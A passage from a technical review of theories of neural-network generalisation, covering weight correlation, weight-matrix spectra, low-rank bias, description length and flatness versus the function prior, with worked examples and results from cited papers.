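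The same applies to programming languages. If the learner has access to a more suitable language, q contains an interpreter for it, which a short command can find. q contains no interpreter for a contrived language with the answers built in, because the learner has no access to such a language. Ebtekar and colleagues call the computer together with its store an information vantage point. They call a predictor accessible if a short program can describe it from that vantage point.

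Their theorem compares this version of Solomonoff induction with any rival predictor p:

loss of the learner − loss of p ≤ information about the data in p's code but not in q.

The inequality holds up to a constant that depends only on the reference computer. To measure the information, one adds p's code to the store and counts how many fewer bits are needed to encode the data. If a rival is 500 bits ahead after any number of predictions, its code must contain about 500 bits of information about the data that the learner did not have. A further proof shows that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers.

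This bound is stronger than the older one, which is based on the length of p. If a rival contains a billion random digits that have nothing to do with the data, the older bound allows it to be billions of bits ahead, while the new one allows almost no lead.

In the example of the two functions on the numbers 0 to 18, a short program can already pick out the identity f₁(x) = x after the single observation that 4 goes to 4. A program that picked out f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) at that stage would need to contain information equivalent to the other two observations. If f₂ were true, a predictor that assumed it from the start would do better, but only because its author put the answer into the code.

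This is a good reply to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, since it rules out languages designed around the answer. It doesn't resolve the problem with approximations. The learner in the theorem runs every program with no time limit, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a real network just because it resembles that learner in some respects. The theorem also guarantees only that no accessible method would have done much better, not that the predictions will be accurate.

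Ebtekar and colleagues see some signs of a universal preference for short programs in neural networks, including the measurements of P(f) and the theorem that random wide networks tend to behave like narrow ones. But they acknowledge that a narrow network is not quite a short program. They also leave open whether weight space favours all short programs, and what this would mean for practical optimisers.

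Another approach is to train a network to imitate Solomonoff induction. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues generated sequences by running random programs with a time limit, and trained networks, including transformers, to predict the next symbol. The trained networks could then predict each symbol of a new sequence from the earlier ones without changing their weights, and larger networks did better. The training data contained many sequences that short programs can print, so networks trained on other data may not learn to favour such sequences.

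Ebtekar and colleagues add that even these training data don't determine how the network behaves on unseen sequences, just as three observations don't determine the other 16 outputs. To do well on new sequences, the network must therefore have had a suitable inductive bias before training. They propose studying how close successful architectures come to a universal bias before training.

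## What do correlations in weight matrices say about generalisation?

A network's weights start out independent, and training makes them correlated. Researchers have used the word "correlated" for at least three properties. Neurons in the same layer may have similar weight vectors. The entries of a weight matrix may depend on one another in ways that change its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. The matrix may also be close to low rank, so that a few patterns account for most of what it does. Some researchers have linked similar neurons to bad generalisation, while others have linked unusually large singular values and low rank to good generalisation.

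### Neurons with similar weights

In *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020) define the weight correlation of a layer as the average, over all pairs of neurons i and j, of

|wᵢ · wⱼ| / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖).

This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. For convolutional layers, the definition uses filters instead of neurons.

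Jin and colleagues connect this quantity to generalisation through a PAC-Bayes bound, a relative of the Occam bound that covers distributions over weights. Let P be a Gaussian around the initial weights and Q a Gaussian around the trained ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap of networks drawn from Q is at most

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

where n is the number of training examples and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. Earlier work usually made the weights in Q independent. Jin and colleagues instead let the weights of different neurons vary together, with a correlation ρ equal to the layer's weight correlation. For a layer with two neurons, this adds −½ ln(1 − ρ²) to the KL term for each input. That is about 0.05 for ρ = 0.3 and 0.83 for ρ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. (The paper's formula omits the factor of ½, which doesn't affect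 the direction of the result.) The bound gets looser because a correlated Gaussian is thinner than an independent one with the same widths. It covers a smaller region of weight space, so it takes more information to specify.

The bound doesn't show that similar neurons harm generalisation, because its extra term depends on the choice of Q. The correlations in Q describe which changes to the weights the bound averages over, and they need not equal the cosines between the trained weight vectors. The theorem holds for any Q, so one could keep the same trained weights, make the weights in Q independent and remove the extra term. That would also change the average training loss under Q, which might rise or fall.

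The experiments give limited support. Jin and colleagues ranked nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 by their generalisation gap, measured in loss. A measure that combined weight correlation with the distance the weights had moved reached a Kendall coefficient of 0.61. Each part alone scored 0.33, and the best rival measure scored 0.44. Nine networks give only 36 pairs, so the combined measure ordered just three more pairs correctly than that rival did. Weight correlation alone was almost the same for VGG16 (0.275), which had the smallest gap (0.55), as for ResNet50 (0.278), which had the largest (2.81).

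These values are also close to what random weights would give. For convolutional layers, the definition compares slices of filters, each with 3 × 3 = 9 numbers in VGG networks. Two random vectors of nine numbers have an average absolute cosine of 0.273. The three VGG networks in the comparison scored 0.273, 0.275 and 0.274, so by this measure their trained filters were about as similar to each other as untrained ones.

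Jin and colleagues also added the correlation term to the loss as a penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty lowered the test error of all four networks by between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points, but each error had an uncertainty of half a point. In the network based on VGG19, it cut the weight correlation from 0.348 to 0.172 but the error only from 11.6% to 11.4%. On MNIST, it lowered one network's error from 4.1% to 3.5% and raised another's from 1.4% to 1.6%. Wider networks may gain less, because the convolutional networks in these tests had only four to eight filters per layer, so two similar filters wasted a large part of a layer.

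### The spectrum of a random matrix

A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of a large matrix whose entries are independent. If the matrix has n rows and m columns, with n ≥ m, and its entries have mean zero and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between

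σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m).

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries are distributed. For a 512 × 512 matrix with σ = 1/√512, a standard initialisation, they range from 0 to 2. A singular value of 5 after training would be a clear sign that the entries are no longer independent draws with that σ.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied this test to a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. After training, most of the singular values in its second hidden layer still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur law, but a few larger ones lay outside it. The gaps between neighbouring singular values also matched those of a random matrix. Only the directions belonging to the largest singular values didn't look random. Thamm and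 colleagues conclude that the network stores what it learned in a few strong patterns on top of a random bulk. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) supports this by citing evidence that setting the bulk singular values to zero does not reduce accuracy.

A random-looking matrix can still contain information. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that perfectly copies a teacher with random weights, so its own weights look random too. They also trained a "lazy" version of their network, in which the weights barely moved. Its second hidden layer kept an almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, yet the network reached 50.4% test accuracy, compared with 55.2% for normal training. Putting the initial weights back into that layer reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that was not visible in its spectrum.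 Thamm and colleagues did find a low-rank change when they subtracted the initial weights.

### Ranking models without test data

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney propose that the shape of the spectrum measures a network's quality. Their theory concerns the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the density of large eigenvalues falls off roughly as a power law,

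density ∝ λ^(−α).

Eigenvalues of size 100 are a hundredth as dense as eigenvalues of size 10 when α = 2, and one ten-thousandth as dense when α = 4. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. Martin and Mahoney interpret a heavier tail as a sign that the layer has captured correlations in the data at many scales, and they predict better generalisation.

*Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) describes a sequence of weight-matrix spectra that runs from random-like, to a random bulk with a few outliers, to heavy-tailed. Reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 moved the fully connected layers of a small AlexNet along this sequence, and the network's test accuracy rose. As with the flat-minima experiments, changing the batch size doesn't isolate the effect of the spectrum. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports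 heavy tails with fairly small exponents in nearly all large pretrained networks.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, then tried to rank published models using only their weights. Their main measure, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over layers. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each measure and the reported test accuracy. A value of −1 means that in every pair of models, the one with the lower measure was more accurate. The measures in the last two columns are the logarithm of a layer's largest eigenvalue and the logarithm of its sum of squared weights, each averaged over layers.

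| Series | Models | Weighted alpha | Largest eigenvalue | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.79 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.89 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Weights alone can rank models impressively well, but the exponent contributes little. Weighted alpha beat the largest eigenvalue only in the ResNet-1K series. Models within a series also differ mainly in depth, so any measure that changes steadily with depth would rank them well.

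The size of the weights can be misleading, as it is for OpenAI's language models GPT and GPT2-small. The two have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better data. Weighted alpha was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, which wrongly ranks GPT as the better model, because some of its layers had unusually small weights. The exponent α by itself ranked them correctly, reaching about 12 in some layers of GPT but staying at or below 6 in GPT2-small. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend α for spotting badly trained models and weighted alpha for comparing well-trained ones, so a user has to know roughly how good a model is before choosing the measure.

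The broader summary covers 108 of more than 400 models. It includes only architectures with at least five models in which the measure correlated positively with test error. This filter removes the failures, so the summary can't show how often the method works.

### What the exponent measures

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, tested 28 measures on 360 transformers they trained to translate and on 51 pretrained ones. Measures of the shape of the weight matrices' spectra tracked test error better than measures of weight size. Measures based on margins or PAC-Bayes bounds predicted the generalisation gap well but not test error.

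Test error and the generalisation gap differ for language models because these models usually don't fit all their training data. One model can have a lower test error than another because it fits the training data better, even if its gap is larger. A measure that tracks test error may therefore reflect how much a model has learned. Such a measure is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't explain why a network that could have memorised its data generalises instead.

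Other statistics of the weights also predict accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors trained on 120,000 small convolutional networks. Using simple statistics of the weights, they ranked networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98. Ranking networks accurately is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory of the spectrum.

Thamm and colleagues question whether the power law exists. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, so its slope should stay constant along the tail. In most of the networks they studied, the slope changed. Formal tests rejected a power law for six of eight spectra. The tails were heavier than those of a random matrix, but in those six cases α only roughly described the tail's shape.

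*SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, limits the claim that smaller exponents are better to the range from 2 to 6, and treats 2 as a critical value below which a layer has trouble learning more. It assumes that the parts of a matrix responsible for generalisation lie in the tail, so it isn't evidence that they do. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives a connection between spectra and generalisation for simplified two-layer networks, in which underfitting and overfitting affect the spectrum differently. The analysis covers only the global minimum of the loss, not the solutions gradient descent finds.

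### The 2026 retest

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, repeated the ranking test in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). For the ResNet series, weighted alpha had a rank correlation with accuracy of −1.00 on the old weights and −0.20 on the weights that the software library torchvision offered in May 2026. Across eight families of current image networks, the correlation was +0.53, so higher weighted alpha went with higher accuracy, the opposite of the prediction. The exponent α alone was a poor predictor on both old and new weights.

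Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights are in some sense over-regularised because developers have tuned them so heavily. If so, the earlier correlation depended on how people trained networks at the time.

They propose a replacement that uses only the last layer. Apart from a constant, it equals

½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

If a layer's two eigenvalues are both 5, their arithmetic and geometric means are also 5 and the measure is 0. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the arithmetic mean is still 5 but the geometric mean is 3, so the measure is about 0.26. Better models should have lower values. The measure's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across the current image networks, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. It was zero for image networks with dropout just before the last layer and slightly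 positive for vision transformers.

This measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, although the paper's title suggests that heavy tails are good. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that, among matrices that fit the training data, the measure favours spectra closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law. They also prove that, for a family of heavy-tailed spectra, there is a best degree of heaviness, and their ResNets overfitted as training moved them past it. However, they had to set one parameter using the epoch with the lowest test error to locate this point for image networks, so they can't yet use the method to predict when to stop training.

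### Priors that match trained weights

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) points out that a heavy-tailed spectrum can come from strong correlations between entries or from independent entries that are occasionally very large. A heavy-tailed spectrum therefore does not prove that weights are correlated. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix would help to distinguish these causes, because it destroys correlations but keeps every value.

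In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) studied the weights of networks trained with SGD. In fully connected networks, individual weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution. In convolutional networks, weights at neighbouring positions in a filter were correlated. Neither finding fits the usual prior of independent Gaussian weights.

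They then built priors to match. Heavy-tailed priors improved classification in fully connected networks and reduced the cold-posterior effect, in which a Bayesian network predicts better when its posterior is artificially sharpened. Spatially correlated Gaussian priors improved classification in ResNets but made the cold-posterior effect slightly stronger. A prior that resembles trained weights can therefore improve predictions without removing the cold-posterior effect, which is a sign that something in the model is wrong. The benefit of heavy tails may depend on the sampling method, since Cheng and colleagues later found little difference between priors with widely varying tails.

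*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that posteriors based on heavy-tailed priors approach the true function at the best possible worst-case rate. This shows that such priors are safe to use, but it doesn't explain why training produces heavy-tailed weights.

### Why decay on two factors favours low rank

Low rank has a clearer mechanism. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix B and then by a matrix A, with no nonlinear units in between. Its function depends only on the product W = AB, but weight decay penalises the factors:

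(λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Many pairs of factors give the same W, and the penalty favours the cheapest pair. The cost of that pair is λ times the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values.

The reason is the same as for a single weight replaced by a product of two. The penalty on a pattern of strength s is smallest, at λs, when each factor contributes a vector of length √s. Splitting every pattern of W evenly this way gives a total penalty of λ times the sum of the singular values.

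No other pair of factors with W = AB has a smaller ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). If the columns of U and V are the output and input directions of the patterns, the sum of the singular values is the trace of UᵀWV, which equals the trace of (UᵀA)(BV). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, which is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). The argument only requires the layer between A and B to be at least as wide as the rank of W.

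The diagonal matrix diag(3, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, so its nuclear norm is 3 + 1 = 4 and its Frobenius norm is √(3² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.16. A rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm has only one nonzero singular value, √10, so its nuclear norm is also about 3.16. Decay on W itself penalises the two matrices equally, while decay on the factors penalises the rank-one matrix less.

The difference also matters when training trades off the penalty against fit to the data. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from W to diag(3, 1), and λ = 1. Decay on W halves both singular values and gives diag(1.5, 0.5), which still has rank two. Decay on the factors of W subtracts 1 from each singular value and gives diag(2, 0), which has rank one. A Gaussian prior on each factor can therefore favour low rank in the product, although the same prior on the product would not.

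Transformers contain products of this kind because, in the standard design, attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. The equivalence is exact only for a penalty in the loss, so it doesn't carry over directly to AdamW.

### Why small initial weights have a similar effect

Gradient descent can favour low rank without any decay. Take one pattern whose strength is the product s = ab, and suppose the data call for a strength of s\*. With infinitely small steps and a = b at the start, the strength changes at the rate

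ds/dt = 2s(s\* − s).

The factor s makes a weak pattern grow slowly. While s is small, it grows roughly as e^(2s\*t), so patterns with a larger target s\* grow exponentially faster.

Suppose the target is diag(3, 1) and both patterns start at a strength of 0.0001. At time 3, the stronger pattern has reached 2.999, while the weaker one is still at about 0.04. The matrix is nearly rank one at this point and stays that way until the weaker pattern has grown too. If the weaker pattern were noise, stopping training at time 3 would leave most of it out. With larger initial weights, the two patterns would appear at more similar times.

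Arora and colleagues (2019) extended this analysis to products of N matrices, in which a singular value s changes at a rate proportional to s^(2−2/N). With three matrices the power is 4/3, compared with 1 for two, so small singular values lag even further behind large ones. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), Saxe and colleagues had already found a similar effect in 2013, in which deep linear networks first learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs and therefore memorise noise late.

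Small initial weights also help because training doesn't change the weights along directions in which the training data never vary, so their initial values along those directions still affect predictions on new data. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) concludes that gradient descent protects generalisation provided these initial values are small.

### A case where rank falls and every norm grows

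Gradient descent from small weights does not always minimise the nuclear norm, although the two mechanisms seem to suggest that it does. Arora and colleagues doubted that any norm could describe its implicit bias, and Razin and Cohen (2020) found a simple case in which none does.

A model has to complete a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 1, whose bottom-right entry is 0, and whose top-left entry x is hidden. Every exact solution has determinant x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so the product of its singular values is 1. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, and their sum, the nuclear norm, has its minimum of 2. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much closer to rank one, but its nuclear norm is 10.2.

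If the matrix is a product of square factors that start small and suitably balanced, and its determinant starts positive, the determinant stays positive under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. To change sign, the determinant would have to pass through zero, which would require a singular value to reach zero. But a singular value shrinks ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it can't reach zero in finite time. A positive determinant means that x times the bottom-right entry is greater than the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the fit improves, the product of the off-diagonal entries approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so x must become very large. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, x must be above about 100.

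As the training loss goes to zero, x grows without limit. Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, while the matrix approaches rank one. Gradient descent here behaves as if it were minimising rank rather than norm. Weight decay would stop the norms from growing indefinitely, because the penalty would eventually outweigh any improvement in the fit. Weight decay and small initial weights can both lead to low rank, but they are different biases and can lead to different solutions.

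### Redundant neurons and short descriptions

The bound of Jin and colleagues appears to be looser for low-rank layers, because low rank makes neurons more similar. In a 512 × 512 layer with random weights, the average absolute cosine between neurons is about 0.035. If the weight vectors instead point in random directions within a ten-dimensional subspace, so that the layer has rank ten, the average is about 0.26. The correlation term in the bound's KL divergence then rises from about 3,900 to 38,000.

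But the low-rank layer takes far fewer numbers to describe. A general 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, whereas a matrix of rank ten is the product of a 512 × 10 and a 10 × 512 matrix, which together have 10,240. The low-rank layer therefore gets a tighter Occam bound under a prior that gives more probability to shorter descriptions.

Both calculations can be correct because they measure different things. The description length measures how compactly the trained weights can be described, and redundant neurons shorten it because their weights can be worked out from those of other neurons. The correlation term depends on the random changes that Q makes to the trained weights, and it is large only because Jin and colleagues gave these changes the same correlations as the trained weights.

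Three of the same researchers dropped that assumption in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They choose the shape of Q to make the bound as tight as possible, given how sensitive the network's output is to changes in each weight. They also quote an older bound that contains, for each layer, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 512 for a 512 × 512 matrix whose singular values are all equal. If the largest singular values stay the same, lower rank therefore tightens the older bound, even though it makes the neurons more alike.

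Trained matrices usually have a random bulk as well as a few strong patterns, so their exact rank is high, but their description need not be long. If the bulk doesn't affect accuracy, the description can leave it out. If the bulk comes from the initial weights, the seed of the random-number generator can reproduce it, and only the change made by training needs a full description. Thamm and colleagues found that this change had a random part of its own, so the description is probably longer than one would expect from the few outlying singular values.

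### Does correlation cause generalisation?

A heavy-tailed spectrum cannot cause generalisation by itself, because the ReLU rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used against sharpness can create one without changing the function. If the weight vectors of a layer's neurons are at right angles, the layer's singular values are the lengths of those vectors, so rescaling the neurons can produce any list of positive singular values. Rescaling separate neurons therefore changes the exponent α, although rescaling the whole matrix does not. Rescaling neurons does not change the matrix's exact rank.

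The spectrum could still depend on the kind of training, and experiments with random labels suggest that it does. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) compares two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, one with real labels and one with shuffled labels. Both fitted more than 99% of their training data, but test accuracy was 98.3% with real labels and 9.9% with shuffled ones. In the input layer, α fell from 6.5 at the start of training to 2.1 with real labels and 3.5 with shuffled ones. With real labels, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay outside the random range, compared with 76% with shuffled labels. The networks had the same architecture, so the labels must have caused these differences.

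The results for rank are less consistent. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner layers of a fully connected network had low rank when trained on true labels and much higher rank when trained on random ones. But in the MNIST experiment, the input layer's effective rank, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, was lower with shuffled labels (0.47) than with real ones (0.61). Low rank in a single layer is therefore not a reliable sign of generalisation. Heavy tails aren't a reliable sign either, since Wilson and colleagues found that their heavy-tailed family was also a very good fit for a layer of a ResNet18 trained on permuted labels.

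*Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks generalised better with penalties favouring heavier-tailed weight spectra than with conventional regularisation, while Jin and colleagues got small gains by making neurons less alike. These results are compatible, because neurons whose weight vectors are at right angles but very unequal in length have no weight correlation and can still have a heavy-tailed spectrum. Neither penalty isolates the effect of the property it targets, since each also changes which functions training reaches.

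The best case for a causal role is low rank in matrix factorisation, where decay on the factors or small initial weights demonstrably produce low rank, which fills in the hidden entries correctly when the true matrix has low rank. Gradient descent also succeeds in wide factorisations where *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that Guess and Check does no better than chance, so the architecture alone can't account for the result. If the true matrix had full rank, the same preference for low rank would fill in the hidden entries incorrectly. Image classifiers have nonlinear units and no known true rank, and most of the evidence about them consists of correlations measured after training.

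## Are these explanations rivals or parts of one account?

The four explanations all relate to the amount of information needed to describe a network's weights. Small weights and broad basins each lower this amount, correlations between weights can lower it further, and the function prior P(f) sets a lower bound on it. The explanations still differ on which solutions training finds among those that take little information to describe, and on whether the architecture or the optimiser is responsible.

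### The information cost of a weight

Suppose a trained network works about equally well when each weight w is off by a random error with standard deviation s. One can then describe the Gaussian N(w, s²) instead of the exact weight. If the prior on each weight is N(0, σ²), the KL divergence of this Gaussian from the prior is

w²/2σ² + ½(s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²)).

This is the weight's information cost in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The term w²/2σ² is the cost of size, which weight decay lowers. The remaining terms are the cost of precision, which is zero at s = σ and rises as s shrinks. A broad basin lowers the precision cost because it allows larger errors in the weight.

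With σ = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the weight's size contributes 0.125 nats. Its precision contributes 1.81 nats if s = 0.02, but only 0.32 if s = 0.1. Shrinking the weight to zero therefore removes less than a tenth of the 1.49 nats that the broader basin removes.

The best s depends on the curvature h of the mean loss along the weight. With N training examples, an error of typical size s raises the summed loss by about Nhs²/2. Minimising this rise plus the information cost gives

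s²/σ² = λ/(h + λ), where λ = 1/(Nσ²).

This λ is the decay coefficient that matches the Gaussian prior. With 50,000 examples, λ is 0.0005, so s = 0.02 corresponds to a curvature of about 0.05 and s = 0.1 to a curvature of 0.0015. For steep directions, multiplying the curvature by 100 adds about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, the same as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument about digits. Each direction contributes 1 − λ/(h + λ) to the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues.

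Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, derive a version for the whole network. It contains the squared norm of the weights and the log determinant of the Hessian, with a constant added to the Hessian's diagonal so that flat directions don't make the determinant zero. They stress that the two Gaussians are choices of code, not a Bayesian prior and posterior. The code works even if the weights didn't come from N(0, σ²), and a poor choice of Gaussian only makes the description longer. The cold-posterior experiments therefore don't count against this use of the Gaussian.

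Shrinking the weights can reduce the size term of the description length while increasing the precision term. If a normalisation layer follows a unit, halving all the weights into the unit leaves its normalised output unchanged but halves the error those weights can tolerate. In the example with s = 0.02, the size term falls from 0.125 to 0.031 nats, while the precision term rises from 1.81 to 2.50. Weight decay in such a layer can therefore make the description longer.

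### How the cost enters a guarantee

Let P be the prior over all the weights and Q the product of the Gaussians around the trained weights. The KL divergences for the individual weights add up to KL(Q‖P), the main term in the PAC-Bayes bound that Jin and colleagues used. With n training examples, the bound implies that the true error, averaged over Q, exceeds the training error, also averaged over Q, by at most about √(KL(Q‖P)/2n).

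A sharper basin can loosen this bound. With s fixed, it raises the average training error under Q, and shrinking s to prevent that raises KL(Q‖P) instead.

For ordinary networks the bound is often useless. A million weights at 0.44 nats each take about 440,000 nats to describe, and with 50,000 examples the square root comes to about 2.1, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Listing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels would take only about 115,000 nats, and Achille and colleagues point out that a description of the weights longer than the labels cannot rule out memorisation. To guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points, the description of the whole network could take only about 1,000 nats, or 0.001 per weight. Nearly all the weights would then have to be almost as uncertain as they were under the prior. This is conceivable, since Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights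 varied across posterior samples about as much as under the prior, but independent Gaussians around a trained network rarely achieve it.

### Why correlations can make the description cheaper

The bound of Jin and colleagues adds a penalty for correlations in Q. This is correct if the width of each weight's distribution stays the same, but correlations can allow much larger widths.

Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. The prior on each weight has standard deviation σ = 0.2, and the network tolerates an error of only 0.02 along the direction that changes the sum, but any error along the direction that doesn't. If the errors in the two weights are independent, both need s = 0.02, and specifying the weights to that precision takes 3.62 nats. A correlated Gaussian can be narrow in the first direction and as wide as the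 prior in the second. Although the correlation between the weights is then −0.98, specifying them takes only 1.81 nats, half as many.

Yi and colleagues apply the same idea to whole layers, with a Q that shrinks the variance only along directions that strongly affect the output. If the output responds to only K directions in each layer, K replaces the square of the layer's width in the worst-case complexity term. With ten such directions and 512 units per layer, 10 replaces 262,144, which tightens the bound about 160-fold, ignoring constants. The tighter bound is valid only if the network is insensitive to the other directions.

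### The floor under the cost

If every draw from Q computes the same function f, KL(Q‖P) is at least ln 1/P(f), where P(f) is the prior probability of f. The two are equal when Q is the prior restricted to the weights that compute f. A basin whose weights all compute f therefore takes at least ln 1/P(f) nats to describe, however flat it is or however small its weights are.

The simplicity bound of Dingle, Camargo and Louis implies that ln 1/P(f) is at least (K(f) − c) ln 2, where c is the length of the network's description. A function whose basin has high probability under the Gaussian prior must therefore have a fairly short program. This links the Gaussian prior, broad basins and simplicity bias, but in one direction only, because some functions with short programs have a tiny P(f).

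### Measuring sharpness and complexity together

If size and precision both matter, a measure of one alone should predict generalisation poorly. Jiang and colleagues tested formulas that combined sharpness with the norm of the weights, but these predicted little better than sharpness by itself. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected the formulas were at fault and tested the two properties without combining them into one number.

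They compared only pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. Such a pair is misordered if the network with the lower values has the larger gap between test loss and training loss. The team paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. Two of the sharpness measures were the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, adjusted for the size of each weight. The other two were finite-scale versions of these, which use larger changes to the weights. The finite-scale trace reflects the average rise in loss after random changes with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. The complexity measures were the norm of the weights; a "function norm", which measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images before their conversion to probabilities; the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path through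 the network; and the product of the layers' largest singular values.

The table shows the percentage of misordered pairs for four of the 16 combinations. Its finite-scale columns use the finite-scale trace. The four pooled architectures are ResNet18 and VGG13, each with and without batch normalisation.

| Networks | Trace, function norm | Finite-scale, function norm | Trace, weight norm | Finite-scale, weight norm |
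|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four architectures, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 65.6 | 29.9 |
| The same plus networks trained with AdamW | 11.5 | 6.6 | 64.6 | 27.0 |
| WideResNet without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 27.7 | 31.3 | 51.0 | 40.0 |

The function norm, which rescaling does not change, worked much better across architectures. Measuring sharpness over a larger region also helped in most settings. For ResNet18 without normalisation, using finite-scale sharpness instead of the trace cut the misordered share from 49.5% to 3.4%, even when paired with the weight norm. But none of the 16 combinations got below 27.7% for the WideResNet without normalisation, so either the measures are poor for that network or something else matters.

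Part of the improvement comes from the scoring rule, which leaves out every pair on which the two measures disagree. On VGG13 with batch normalisation, finite-scale sharpness alone misordered 21.2% of all pairs and the function norm alone 24.1%, while together they misordered 2.8% of the pairs on which they agreed. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would misorder about 8% of the pairs on which they agreed, which is still more than the observed 2.8%.

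The function norm also has an advantage because Cheng's team measured the gap in loss, not in classification errors. A network with larger outputs is more confident, so its test loss is higher on every image it gets wrong, even if it makes no more mistakes. The function norm may therefore partly predict overconfidence. Repeating the analysis with error rates would show how much.

### Flatness against the function prior

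If flatness matters mainly because broad basins belong to functions with a high P(f), P(f) should predict generalisation even where flatness doesn't. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, using two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added varying numbers of mislabelled images to the training data to get networks that fitted the same training images but generalised differently. They measured sharpness as Keskar's team had, and estimated P(f) with the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks.

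With plain SGD, networks with higher log P(f) consistently had lower test error. Flatter networks also tended to have lower test error, but with much more scatter. When the team trained a small fully connected network with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly searches for flat regions, the correlation between flatness and test error broke down, while the correlation with log P(f) barely changed. The difference between the two measures was smaller for a ResNet50, where flatness remained better correlated with test error under Adam.

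The team also followed a single network after it had fitted all its training images. Its sharpness kept falling for hundreds of passes through the data, even though its predictions, and therefore its P(f), stayed the same. Rescaling the layers made the sharpness jump, but it soon fell again as training continued. So in this case, lopsided weights like those in Dinh and colleagues' objection did not last under ordinary training.

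These results support treating flatness as an imperfect local measure of volume. In the network with seven binary inputs, functions with a higher P(f) also tended to have flatter basins. But the success of P(f) depends partly on the task. Here f is the network's list of labels for both the training and the test images, and mistakes lower P(f) only if the correct labels are probable under the prior. On a task whose true labels were as improbable under the prior as random ones, P(f) would not identify the best solutions. P(f) measures how well the true labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 suit these networks, but it doesn't explain why they suit them.

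### How tight are the guarantees for language models?

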